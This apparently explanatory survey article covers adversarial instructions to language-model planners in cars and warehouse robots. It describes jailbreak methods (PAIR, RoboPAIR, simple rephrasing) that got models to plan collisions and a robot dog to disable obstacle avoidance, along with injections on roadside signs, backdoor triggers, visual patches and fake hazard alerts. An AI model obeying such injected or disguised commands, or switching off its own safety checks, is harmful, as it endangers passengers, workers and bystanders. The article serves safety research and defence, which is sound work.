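# Adversarial instructions to language-model-driven cars and warehouse robots: safety, assurance and standards

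## What a language-model planner does in a car or a warehouse robot

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text as output. Since about 2023, engineers have been connecting these models to machines such as cars and warehouse robots. The model is usually in the planning layer, which decides what the machine does next and sits above the controllers that steer, brake and move it. This lets a passenger or warehouse worker give instructions in ordinary sentences, and lets the machine respond to things that older software handled badly, such as a handwritten notice or an unusual accident scene.

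Adversarial instructions, meaning language intended to make the machine behave unsafely, can enter through the same opening. A passenger can speak one, and a stranger can print one on a sign. How much harm they can do depends on what the model's output connects to, which varies widely between designs.

### The modular design

Early driverless cars ran on a chain of separate programs. In *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues trace the design to the vehicles of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars in mock city traffic. In this design, perception software turns camera, radar and laser data into a list of objects. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre (keep lane, yield, stop, turn), often by hand-written rules, and a controller converts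 the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure.

Suppose the navigation system sends "turn left" to the behaviour planner just as a pedestrian steps into the side road. The planner also has a list of objects and their predicted paths, and its rule allows the turn only if the crossing will stay clear for as long as the car needs to pass. The crossing is not clear, so the planner selects "yield" and the controller receives a path that ends before the pedestrian. The car turns once the pedestrian has gone. In this design, "turn left" is a request that the planner checks against the scene every time. An engineer can read the rule and test it on thousands of simulated crossings.

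The chain has well-known weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues point out that later stages don't correct early errors, so if perception misses the pedestrian, the rule is never applied. Rare situations that nobody wrote a rule for are also a problem. Developers therefore moved towards end-to-end systems, in which one neural network learns from recorded driving to map sensor data to a path.

Such a network will probably wait for the pedestrian too, since the drivers in its training data did. But no specific part of the system contains the rule to wait any longer. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the loss of an explicit safety mechanism, because the network must learn from data alone whether to follow a navigation command or delay it. Free-form language makes this harder to learn, because people can say anything instead of choosing from a few fixed commands.

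### Three ways to add a language model

This subject involves two kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so another program has to turn the answer into motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text and outputs a movement or a trajectory (a path with timing). To illustrate the difference, suppose a passenger says "pull over after the bus stop" while a cyclist is coming up along the kerb.

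The most conservative arrangement leaves an existing planner in charge and uses the language model as an adviser. In *LeAD*, a research system by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), an ordinary driving network runs continuously and the language model stays idle until the car gets stuck. A safety controller first stops the car. After a set waiting time, software gives the model a deliberately coarse description of the scene in words, stating each object's type, its rough position and which of eight directions it is heading in. The model reasons through the scene and picks from preset options such as "lane change left" or "decelerate". Each option corresponds to a preset steering curve, speed and duration, which then pass through a safety controller.

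To give the model enough freedom at low speed, the designers relaxed some of the controller's safety margins for moves the model selects, and kept only basic collision avoidance. The model therefore has its influence exactly when the ordinary checks are weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested the system only in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, where it completed 93% of the route distance.

*LeAD* does not take requests from passengers. An adviser that did would turn the sentence about the bus stop into a goal, such as stopping at the kerb a few metres past the shelter, and pass it to the ordinary planner. The planner would treat that goal like "turn left" and let the cyclist pass first. A malicious sentence could still produce a silly goal or a needless stop, but the planner would apply the same rules to it as to any other command.

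A language model can also plan by calling functions. Engineers define a fixed set of functions, the model outputs the name of one with its input values, and conventional software carries it out. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes DrivingBench, the clearest example with a real car. Three researchers connected general-purpose models to a rented Toyota Corolla in a parking lot and gave them three functions. The first returns camera frames and the car's speed and steering angle. The second sets the car's direction, steering percentage, speed and duration of motion, and includes a short reason for the command. The third brakes immediately. The car starts to brake when a motion command runs out, so the model has to send the next command in time to keep the car moving.

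Asked to pull over, a model in this position would look at the frames, find the bus stop, send a short motion, and look again. It would also have to notice the cyclist, because the values it sends contain no information about cyclists. The function layer limits how large a mistake can be. The researchers capped the speed at 3.5 metres per second and limited how fast the steering wheel could turn, and a person sat with a foot over the brake. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the 134.7-metre course of cones on its second attempt, in 5 minutes 22 seconds, an average of about 0.4 metres per second. The best of the other three models completed 45% of the course. There was no traffic, and the researchers do not propose the arrangement for road use.

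Functions can also be defined at a much higher level than this, such as "go to station 12" or "pick up the tote", and robot developers often prefer to do so. Ordinary code beneath each function plans the path and avoids obstacles. A car with a "pull over at this location" function would be close to the adviser design, including in how it handles the cyclist. Knowing that the model can only call approved functions is therefore weak assurance until one also knows how much checking happens below them.

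In a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network takes in the instruction and the camera images and outputs a trajectory. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual parts as a vision encoder that compresses the images into numbers, a language processor that handles the instruction, and an action decoder that outputs either points along a future path or steering, throttle and brake values directly. For "pull over after the bus stop", the output might be a series of positions over the next few seconds, curving to the kerb. Whether the car waits for a cyclist depends on what the network learned in training. The network need not produce an intermediate goal that anyone could inspect.

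Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. OpenDriveVLA, one of the models in the survey by Jiang and colleagues, before it produces a trajectory, turns an instruction like "turn right at the church" into readable intermediate steps that engineers can check. In other systems, the model writes out its reasoning as it drives.

Judging whether a VLA obeys instructions, good or bad, requires a closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it sees next, as in real driving. Small errors accumulate, and the car can end up in places no recording contains. In an open-loop test, researchers show the model recorded footage, which plays on whatever the model outputs, and compare the path it proposes with the path they expected. The two tests can give very different results. SimLingo, a research VLA, had an 83% success rate on language-instructed lane changes in open loop. When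 Xie and colleagues ran it in closed loop, on simulated roads with no other traffic and every light green, it completed no instructed lane changes.

That result affects how attack figures should be read, because a model that cannot carry out a lane change will also fail to carry out a dangerous one, and will look safe when it is only incapable. Xie and colleagues therefore measure both whether a model follows safe instructions and whether it holds back on unsafe ones. Attack figures can also overstate the danger, since a bad path proposed for a single recorded frame may not lead to a crash if the model corrects itself a moment later.

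### How a warehouse divides the work

Other software usually chooses what a warehouse robot fetches. At the top level, a warehouse management system records stock and orders and issues jobs, such as bringing three items from particular shelves to packing by two o'clock. A fleet manager assigns each job to a robot, plans routes so that robots do not block each other in the aisles, and maintains the shared map, including keep-out zones that robots are programmed not to enter. The individual robot works out where it is, follows its route and steers around obstacles. The lowest level is the safety controller, a separate computer that takes signals from emergency-stop buttons and from a laser scanner monitoring the protective field around the robot. If a person steps into that field, the safety controller stops the robot, regardless of commands from the other three levels.

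Developers can put a language model at any of the upper levels, and the effect of an instruction depends on which one they choose. For example, a supervisor might type "have the pallet robot wait past the packing station, and take the short way". A model in the management system could at most reorder jobs. A model in the fleet manager could request a route through an aisle closed for repairs, which a conventional route planner might or might not refuse. A VLA on the robot itself would produce the movement directly.

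Amazon, the largest operator, has mostly made public statements about the upper levels. In July 2025 it announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and introduced DeepFleet, a model for coordinating robot traffic that it expected to cut travel time by 10%. DeepFleet is in the same broad family of AI as language models, but it learned from the movements of robots and does not take instructions in sentences. In October 2025 Amazon presented Project Eluna, an assistant that advises human operations managers and takes questions in ordinary language, and planned a pilot at one site in Tennessee. At that time, an Amazon research group said it aimed to develop robots that act on spoken or typed commands.

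None of these uses should touch the safety controller, partly because it is hard to show by testing that a language model is reliable enough. A safety function, such as an emergency stop, is one that engineers build and verify to a stated reliability because people depend on it. A typical requirement for stopping a robot before it reaches someone is fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that λ is below one per million hours, a developer needs about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous running. A thousand robots could collect those hours in about four months, but the result would hold only for that version of the software in that kind of building, and the developer would have to repeat the test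 after each update.

Engineers avoid this problem by keeping safety functions simple. A scanner, a small controller and a relay have known component failure rates, so a designer can duplicate them, have each channel check the other, and calculate the chance that both fail together. Nobody can do that calculation for a network with billions of parameters that accepts any sentence in any language. Keeping the safety functions separate from the planner also lets engineers change the planner every month without affecting those functions, and it means that no sentence can reach the emergency stop. Cars follow the same principle less completely, because a car at speed has no safe response as simple as cutting the motors, and stopping dead on a motorway is dangerous.

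### What is on the road in late 2026

The consumer systems described here are at Level 2 on the driving-automation scale set by SAE, an engineering body. At this level the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise and remains responsible. The same companies are only testing or planning robotaxis at Level 4, where the car drives itself within set conditions and nobody has to be ready to take over.

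Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, was early to offer spoken driving commands. 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* reports that the company presented its VLA in July 2025, with commands including "pull over", "move forward 50 meters" and "speed up", and that delivery to customers was due that August. Xie and colleagues list it among the VLAs that have since reached customer cars. According to Lang Xianpeng, who heads the company's work on autonomous driving, the model produces about ten outputs a second, compared with about three for its earlier VLM. At 50 km/h, a car travels roughly 1.4 metres between the VLA's outputs and 4.6 metres between the VLM's, which partly explains why carmakers had used language models as occasional advisers. According to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), Li Auto announced a successor, Mach VLA, in June 2026, with a new version planned for the third quarter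 and a promise to match Tesla's driver-assistance software in the fourth, but these plans are little evidence of what owners now have.

In Li Auto's account, the model first puts what it perceives into words and then derives an action from them. Its competitor XPeng says that its second-generation system, VLA 2.0, drops the language model as an intermediate translator and handles images, words and motion in one network (Monika, *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*). XPeng's cars still take spoken instructions. In August 2026 the company presented version 6.3.0 of its software, which has a component named Master Agent that splits a spoken request into tasks and passes them to other parts of the car. The release also included voice commands for pulling over and for parking nearby, according to the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer in *小鹏第二代VLA大模型首次重大升级 AI从理解空间走向理解时空*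 (2026).

The general rollout of that version began on 22 September, along with a smaller model for cars with weaker computers. Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) also mentions a voice command for leaving a parking space. "Pull over" is therefore now an ordinary consumer feature in China. XPeng also runs the technology in its humanoid robot, IRON. TechNode reported that XPeng's chief executive has named Volkswagen as the model's launch customer. XPeng plans deliveries outside China from 2027.

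The Mercedes-Benz CLA is harder to classify. At the CES trade show in January 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised that the car would ship with its full driving software, including the reasoning abilities of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's VLA family, in the United States in the first quarter and in Europe in the second, Electrek reported. Those dates slipped. The driver-assistance system, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, is already available in China. In the United States, selected customers in California get early access in December 2026 and everyone else has to wait until spring 2027, writes DeMattia in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*. Germany approved the system in November, with early access in Stuttgart and Munich from December and a launch in the first half of 2027, according to Ashby (2026) in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*.

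It is unclear how much of Alpamayo the production software contains. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo as a set of open models on which developers can build, and its production software as a refined and hardened version of those capabilities. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, notes that an October 2026 agreement between the two companies names an "Alpamayo Stack" as driving software for future cars but does not specify models or dates. The driver's controls matter more for adversarial instructions than the software's name. The driver enters a destination and presses a button on the steering wheel, which leaves much less room for a spoken adversarial instruction than Li Auto's or XPeng's commands do. Text on signs could still carry such instructions, since any camera-based system may process it.

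The Mercedes system also keeps some of the modular design. NVIDIA runs a classical safety stack in parallel with the end-to-end network to provide redundancy and guardrails. This stack does some of the explicit checking that the behaviour planner used to do.

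## What makes an instruction adversarial

An instruction is adversarial when somebody has chosen its words to make the machine behave unsafely and those words reach the planner. The wording alone is rarely enough to identify one. "Change lanes now" is a routine request on an empty road. It is adversarial if a passenger says it because a motorcycle is alongside, but a mistake if the passenger hasn't seen the motorcycle. Classifying an instruction requires knowing who sent it, through which channel, and whether it would be unsafe everywhere or only in the current scene.

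### Sender, channel and scene

The sender's intention separates an attack from an accident. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles that run on large AI models, uses "security" for protection against deliberate adversaries and "safety" for a wider class that includes honest errors. It points out that an attack and an error can have the same physical result, but the difference still matters for testing. An inattentive driver occasionally gives a bad instruction at a bad moment, and a developer can estimate how often. An attacker waits for the bad moment and repeats whatever worked last time, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is weak evidence that a system will withstand attacks.

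The channel through which an instruction arrives determines where a defence has to go. Liu and colleagues record where an attack first enters a system separately from the technique it uses, since one technique can enter at several points. A passenger's sentence arrives through the channel designed for commands, and the issue is whether that passenger may give that command. If a stranger prints the same sentence on a poster, the camera works and the software reads the words correctly, but the model then makes the error of treating them as an order.

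Text can also reach a planner from records, such as a free-text note attached to a warehouse job. Only two of the 58 attack studies in the survey cover stored or retrieved text. Such text is a risk because it can persist. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes how a malicious rule from an untrusted document can enter an office assistant's long-term memory and return in a later session as trusted guidance. A false note that an aisle has reopened could do the same in a warehouse.

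A few orders, such as driving at pedestrians, are unsafe in any scene. Xie and colleagues test these separately from orders that are dangerous only at the moment they arrive, and call only the first group "adversarial". That is convenient for a benchmark but too narrow for a definition, because it excludes a lane change requested by a passenger who has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. It would also encourage the wrong defence, a filter that looks for dangerous wording. Such a filter can catch an order to hit someone but not "change lanes now". To catch that, some part of the system has to compare the request with conditions on the road.

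### Attacks and accidents that look alike

Two terms from computer security, jailbreak and indirect prompt injection, overlap with this definition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a prompt from the system's own user that circumvents restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants commands in material that the model will read, and the user is often the victim. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also distinguishes the two by aim, with a jailbreaker wanting prohibited content and an injector wanting to take over the task or steal data.

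The terms "jailbreak" and "indirect injection" cover only part of the problem on a machine that moves. A passenger who orders a car through a red light is giving an adversarial instruction, but it is not a jailbreak if nobody trained the model to refuse. The terms can also overlap, because "jailbreak" refers to a technique and "indirect" to the route an instruction takes. According to NIST, attackers also use jailbreak techniques in indirect injections, so a poster could carry a jailbreak.

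The table sets these attacks beside the failures that people most easily confuse with them.

| Case | Driving example | Warehouse example | Adversarial instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain malicious command | A passenger orders the car through a red light to frighten a cyclist | A worker with a grudge sends a robot at full speed towards a packing table | Yes |
| Jailbreak | A passenger wraps a request to mount the pavement in an invented story | A worker persuades the planner that a keep-out zone is part of a game | Yes, if the aim is unsafe movement |
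| Indirect prompt injection | A poster at a crossing tells cars to keep going while people are on the road | A label on a carton directs the robot into an area where people are working | Yes, if the aim is unsafe movement |
| Conflicting instruction | A driver looking at a phone asks for a lane change into a motorcycle | A supervisor asks for the short route, unaware that a fitter is repairing a rack there | No, the sender means no harm |
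| Garbled speech recognition | The passenger says "don't turn here" and the software drops the "don't" | "Aisle fifteen" becomes "aisle fifty", which is closed | No, nobody chose those words |
| Backdoor | The model drives normally until a trigger appears, then accelerates towards an obstacle | A robot works normally until a particular object comes into view | No, the attacker altered the model beforehand |
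| Visual patch | A wordless pattern on a bus shelter makes the model overlook a pedestrian | A pattern on a box makes the model take a person for shelving | No, the attack uses no language |

Garbled speech is the most ordinary of these failures. *Vision and Language* (2026) notes that a transcription error can change an instruction's meaning without the passenger knowing. Robustness tests should therefore separate slips from hostile wording. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) does this by distinguishing changes that preserve the passenger's goal from changes that contradict it. Slips and attacks also need different remedies, because having the car repeat an instruction before acting lets an honest passenger correct it but doesn't stop an attacker, who will just confirm it.

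In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before deployment so that the machine misbehaves when a trigger appears and performs normally otherwise. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists several forms of trigger, including a word in a task description. An attack triggered by a word looks like an instruction, but the word can be harmless and the person who says it may have no part in the attack. The trigger can also be an object. *AttackVLA* (2025) shows a robot that fails at its task when a basketball is in view. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) cites an earlier backdoor attack with near-perfect success at producing dangerous actions such as accelerating towards obstacles. Screening what people say to the machine is little help against backdoors. Ordinary testing is little help too, because the model passes until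 someone happens on the trigger. NIST warns that further training may not remove the backdoor.

A visual patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to disrupt a model's reading of an image. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed such patches on a bus-shelter advertising panel and a motorway billboard in the CARLA simulator. Three vision-language driving models recommended the attacker's chosen action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patch. These figures count recommendations, not crashes. An attacker need not know which model a car uses, because patches made for one model kept 73% to 91% of their original strength on others (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for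 Autonomous Driving*).

The patch at the bus shelter suppressed detection of a pedestrian, which fits the usual description of a patch as something that makes the machine misperceive the scene. The billboard patch fits that description less well, because the researchers aimed it at the model's recommendation itself, and it could push the model to turn right towards a concrete barrier that remained in plain view. A patch differs from an instruction because no person could read an order in it. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies signs that any passer-by can read, so better image processing, which may remove a patch, will only make their words clearer.

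### Why a machine cannot ignore outside text

A language model receives instructions and data through the same input, and NIST traces indirect prompt injection to this. The usual remedy is to treat text from outside as data and never as commands. Developers can filter instructions out of third-party material, mark that material as untrusted, or tell the model to disregard any instructions in it. This suits an assistant that summarises email, because a summary rarely requires following instructions in the inbox. There are exceptions even in office work, such as the case Chang, Nikolić and colleagues give of a user who asks an assistant to carry out the instructions in a document. That request turns text that would otherwise be data into a legitimate command.

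A car routinely has to obey instructions from outside, such as stop signs, painted arrows, temporary notices and a traffic officer's raised hand, whatever its passenger wants. A warehouse robot has to treat floor markings and taped-off spills the same way.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three signs that all carry the words "turn right". One steers traffic round a roadblock, one concerns parking and is irrelevant to the car's task, and one sends the car off a cliff. A filter that removes instructions would remove all three. When the researchers put such a filter on an image-editing agent, the success of misleading text and the use of helpful text both fell to zero. This result was nearly guaranteed, because they told the filter to flag any instruction or warning, and the helpful text consisted of notices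 such as copyright warnings rather than road signs. It still shows that a literal "data, never commands" rule would block helpful text along with misleading text.

Leaving the model to decide which instructions to follow is no better. In the same study, an unprotected model looking at edited street scenes turned right because of a roadside advertisement and drove past a "Road Closed" sign. These are single demonstrations, but they show both possible errors, which are following text that should be ignored and ignoring text that should be followed.

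Researchers disagree about what principle should replace the simple rule. Liu and colleagues argue that a machine may use text in the environment to interpret the scene, but that the text should not override an authenticated user's goal. Taken literally, this would let a passenger's "drive on" override the road-closed sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues count a sign as helpful if and only if following it keeps the plan safe, even against the user's wishes. Their criterion is better for judging outcomes but hard to apply in advance, because the machine must already have determined which action is safe.

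Liu and colleagues propose that each piece of information carry a record of its source and of what it may influence. A machine could then obey a notice to stop, slow down or keep out with little proof, because obeying a false one usually causes a delay. It would need much more proof before obeying text that tells it to proceed, speed up or enter, because obeying a false instruction of that kind can kill somebody.

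The asymmetry also has limits away from motorways, because attackers can exploit a machine that stops for anybody. Steinberg and Gal describe a cheap loudspeaker behind a warehouse shelf that plays fake hazard alerts until work halts. They tested four models on simulated household tasks, and every change to the models' written instructions that made fake alerts less effective also made the models respond less to genuine hazards. Whether such an alert is an adversarial instruction in the strict sense depends on whether the stop endangers someone, as it would if the robot were holding a load over a person's head, or only sabotages the work, as it would in an empty aisle.

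### Whose word counts

The hard cases are those in which an honest person may need the machine to do something that an attacker would also ask for.

A handwritten detour sign propped against a barrier could come from the police, a utility crew, a resident whose street has flooded, or a prankster. The car can't tell which from the handwriting, but it can check most of what matters without knowing the author. It can look ahead for signs of a closure, such as a hole, standing water or a works vehicle, and use a map to check whether the street the arrow points to is open to cars. The car would lose a few minutes by following a false sign down a legal street, but it could drive into a hole by ignoring a true one. It should therefore follow the sign while obeying every ordinary traffic rule, and refuse if the arrow points up a footpath.

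Current models seem to do some of this checking, but unevenly. In tests by Steinberg and Gal, a fake report of a motor fault, which no camera could confirm or rule out, stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials, while a fake report of an approaching child stopped it in 2.0%. Chang, Xue and colleagues found the opposite failure on a real robot arm, where an agent built on GPT-4o ignored a handwritten warning of wet paint and planned to move the painted toy. The sign also shows a gap in the definition, because robbers could use a detour to bring a car to a quiet street, endangering the passenger even though the car drives safely throughout. "Behave unsafely" therefore has to cover where the machine takes people as well as how it drives.

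A road worker who waves a car through a red light is permitting something that the light forbids. The wave is a gesture, so the definition of an adversarial instruction must count conventional signals as language. A police officer directing traffic normally outranks the light, but a road worker's power to do so varies from place to place. A high-visibility jacket is weak evidence that the wave is legitimate, since anybody can buy one. Cones, stopped cross-traffic and several cars that have already gone through on the same signal are better evidence, though none of these is proof.

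Even a properly authorised worker can overlook a cyclist when waving a car forward, and the wave is then a conflicting instruction. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues write that, in software, trusting a source does not authorise every instruction that comes from it. The car still has to check the crossing. But if it does not follow a genuine signal, it blocks the junction, perhaps with an ambulance behind it. A reasonable policy is to creep forward when the evidence is good and the crossing is visibly clear, and otherwise to hand the decision to the driver or, in a robotaxi, to a remote operator.

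A passenger who asks a car to speed to hospital can choose the destination but cannot authorise the car to break the speed limit. The car cannot confirm a heart attack, but its best response is to take the fastest lawful route and offer to call an ambulance, whether or not the emergency is real. Over ten kilometres of clear road, driving at 70 km/h instead of 50 saves less than three and a half minutes and nearly doubles the energy of any collision. Those minutes could occasionally save a life. In the Level 2 cars now on sale, a refusal matters little because the driver can still press the accelerator. A robotaxi passenger has no pedal, so the company has to decide in advance how the car should respond.

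There is little evidence that current models handle such requests well. *Language2Drive* (2026) includes six requests that conflict with safety, law or physical possibility, such as exceeding a speed limit or following another car by less than one second. Of the seven systems tested, one behaved safely in five cases, another in four, and the rest in one or none. Only two systems ever carried out a forbidden request, so most of the unsafe results had some cause other than obedience. Six cases are too few to rank the systems. None of the seven could tell the passenger why it had not complied.

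A supervisor who orders a robot into a closed aisle to free a trapped worker has the strongest claim to be obeyed. The supervisor has authority over the robots and can prove it with a badge or a login, and the worker could die if the robot wrongly refuses. But the aisle may be closed because a rack is about to fall, and reopening it may be someone else's decision. An attacker would also be likely to make up a story about a trapped worker.

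Verifying a speaker's identity does little good if the model receives the result only as more text. Steinberg and Gal labelled the operator's speech as verified and the intruder's as unknown. Compared with unlabelled speech, this cut the success rate of fake alerts from 11.8% to 4.9% on one model, barely changed it on another and slightly raised it on the remaining two. Moving the operator's messages to a separate text channel worked better, with success rates between 2.2% and 3.9% on all four models. The test used fake alerts rather than rescue orders, but the comparison favours enforcing authority outside the model. In the warehouse, the supervisor should therefore lift the keep-out zone through the fleet manager, with a login and perhaps a second person's approval, rather than by instructing the planner.

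Even then, the robot may not be able to free the worker, because lifting a load off someone requires it to come closer than its protective field allows, and the safety controller will stop it. A trained person has to carry out the rescue using a manual control. If such a person is within reach, the planner can refuse every plea to enter a closed aisle, including genuine ones, without leaving anyone trapped.

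## Instructions spoken or typed to a driving model

An attacker who can speak or type to a driving model only has to get it to act on an order, without disguising the order as part of the scenery, as the signs in CHAI do. Experiments seem to disagree on how easily this happens. Some models made serious errors when their instructions changed. NVIDIA's Alpamayo mostly ignored clearly written malicious text, but it drove differently when researchers misspelt a harmless prompt.

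### Getting past a refusal

Early work treated driving models like chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 a method called PAIR automated the search for wordings that get past these refusals. One language model, the attacker, writes a request, and the target model answers it. A third model, the judge, scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a full jailbreak). The attacker receives the answer and the score, then tries again.

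Robey writes in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog* that PAIR suits robots poorly because it tends to extract information, such as a tutorial, when someone attacking a robot wants an action. The target's answer may also call functions the robot does not have. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) adapted the method in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* and called the result RoboPAIR. They gave the attacking model a description of the robot's functions and examples of harmful actions, and added a fourth model, a syntax checker, which scores whether the robot could execute the answer. The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops early only if the judge and the checker both give the maximum score.

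The driving target was Dolphins, an open NVIDIA vision-language model that accepts short videos. The researchers chose seven dangerous actions, among them hitting a bus, driving through a crowded crossing and running a red light. They paired each action with a video of a real street and tried each method five times per action. Asked directly, Dolphins complied in 5 of 35 attempts, all of them requests to accelerate through a stop sign. PAIR succeeded in 9 of 35 attempts and RoboPAIR in all 35.

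A much simpler method also succeeded in all 35 attempts. The researchers asked directly, let the model refuse, and then asked again without the incriminating details. Dolphins was evidently refusing only certain wordings, and the researchers could find others without an automated search. Robey and colleagues suspect that many deployed robots are equally vulnerable to thinly veiled requests, partly because whether an action is harmful depends on the scene.

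An attempt on Dolphins counted as a success if the model wrote a plan that would be dangerous for a vehicle to carry out. Two human annotators checked the answers, and no vehicle carried out the plans. The two other targets were robots, and RoboPAIR succeeded in 35 of 35 attempts on each. On the Jackal, a wheeled research robot with GPT-4o as its planner, an attempt counted only if the planner used its functions to act towards the harmful goal. For one task, finding the most damaging place for a bomb, the researchers' example ends in a written answer. On the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog, an attempt counted only if the dog physically performed the action.

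The Go2's functions included a switch for obstacle avoidance. The researchers got the model to turn it off, and the robot dog then walked into whatever was in its path. The jailbreak exposed a design mistake, because a planner that accepts free-form language should never have had the switch.

### Changing the words on a fixed route

A dangerous written plan is weak evidence of how a car will behave when its instructions go wrong. In ICR-Drive (April 2026), Hamid and colleagues repeated simulated journeys in CARLA and changed only the instruction. They kept the route, weather, traffic density and random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) the same so that differences between runs would come mainly from the instruction.

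They tested two publicly released research models, LMDrive and the similarly designed BEVDriver, on LangAuto, a benchmark that Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LMDrive* along with the model of that name. LangAuto gives the car only sentences, such as an order to turn left at the next junction, and updates them as the car moves, whereas earlier CARLA benchmarks used target points or fixed commands.

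For each route, Hamid and colleagues produced eight altered versions of the instructions in each of four categories. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but changes the words. An ambiguous version drops a detail, so that a left turn becomes just a turn. A noisy version contains typing errors, odd capitals or changed punctuation. A misleading version gives a different manoeuvre, such as right instead of left, and is worded to sound authoritative, either by telling the car to disregard its navigation or by presenting the order as a system update.

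LangAuto's driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 80% of a route with an infraction score of 0.7 scores 56. The simulator ends the run if the car strays too far from the route. The table gives average driving scores for routes under 150 metres and over 500 metres. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for instructions built with fixed templates and the second is for instructions written by GPT-4o.

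| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrase | 55.5 / 53.0 | 61.2 / 61.3 | 40.8 / 43.6 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| Ambiguity | 55.2 / 36.6 | 60.4 / 60.6 | 28.5 / 29.5 | 31.3 / 34.3 |
| Noise | 56.0 / 55.2 | 69.7 / 68.2 | 45.1 / 30.6 | 42.8 / 46.2 |
| Misleading | 36.8 / 43.0 | 37.7 / 57.4 | 31.2 / 27.8 | 34.7 / 28.9 |

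On short routes, the misleading templates cut both models' overall scores roughly in half, mostly because the cars completed less of the planned route. LMDrive's route completion fell from 74.9% to 45.5% and BEVDriver's from 81.3% to 43.3%. Their infraction scores fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.855 for LMDrive and from 0.874 to 0.861 for BEVDriver. A car that obeys an order to turn right instead of left can do so safely and still score badly because it has left the planned route. The low scores are therefore better evidence that an attacker can divert the car than that an attacker can crash it. Diversion is still serious for a passenger if an attacker wants to take them somewhere else.

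The infraction score can improve while the driving gets worse. BEVDriver's route completion fell from 59.7% to 32.0% with ambiguous templates on long routes, while its infraction score improved from 0.820 to 0.949. Hamid and colleagues attribute such gains to cars that leave the route early and so have fewer chances to break a rule. They recommend judging robustness by route completion and by the worst drop in driving score.

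The long-route results are also erratic. LMDrive scored higher with template-generated typing errors than with none, but lower with typing errors generated by GPT-4o. In the original tests by Shao and colleagues, LMDrive's scores on repeated long-route runs had a spread of roughly two to four points, so its 4.4-point loss under misleading templates could be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for BEVDriver's losses of 14 and 20 points.

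The experiment cannot separate the effect of the claimed authority from the effect of the order that came with it. The altered text replaced the original instruction, so the car never received the left turn it was supposedly overriding, only an order to turn right with some words about overrides attached. LangAuto gives the model no other source for the route. None of the four families included a plain "turn right" for comparison.

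Shao and colleagues included misleading instructions in LMDrive's training data and marked each as completed after about a second, so that the model would learn to drop it. These were instructions that would be unsafe or illegal on the road at that moment, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. The training therefore did not cover safe, legal instructions that go against the passenger's wishes, such as a right turn at an ordinary crossroads when the passenger wanted to go left.

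A low driving score does not necessarily mean that the model obeyed a false instruction either. With GPT-4o's misleading instructions on short routes, LMDrive completed only 45.2% of the distance, yet its infraction score rose slightly. Hamid and colleagues interpret this as the model avoiding the contrary manoeuvre but then failing to finish the route. With the template instructions, they describe cars that followed the false order off the planned road. These two faults would need different fixes, and the driving score alone does not distinguish them.

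### Misspelt text and Alpamayo

Speech recognition and typing both introduce errors. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether such errors could push a car off course without changing what the text means. The study tested versions 1 and 1.5 of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, which outputs a trajectory and a short piece of reasoning about the scene. NVIDIA trained version 1 on examples and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, for version 1.5. The attacker can change capitals, scramble words and alter characters, but cannot insert a new instruction or see inside the model.

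The main tests garbled the models' default prompt, which is 29 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). This makes the comparison with speech errors less convincing, because a fixed prompt doesn't need to be spoken. Version 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, which a car might well receive by voice. Garbling those commands changed the trajectory in 12.4% of open-loop samples, compared with 11.5% for the default prompt.

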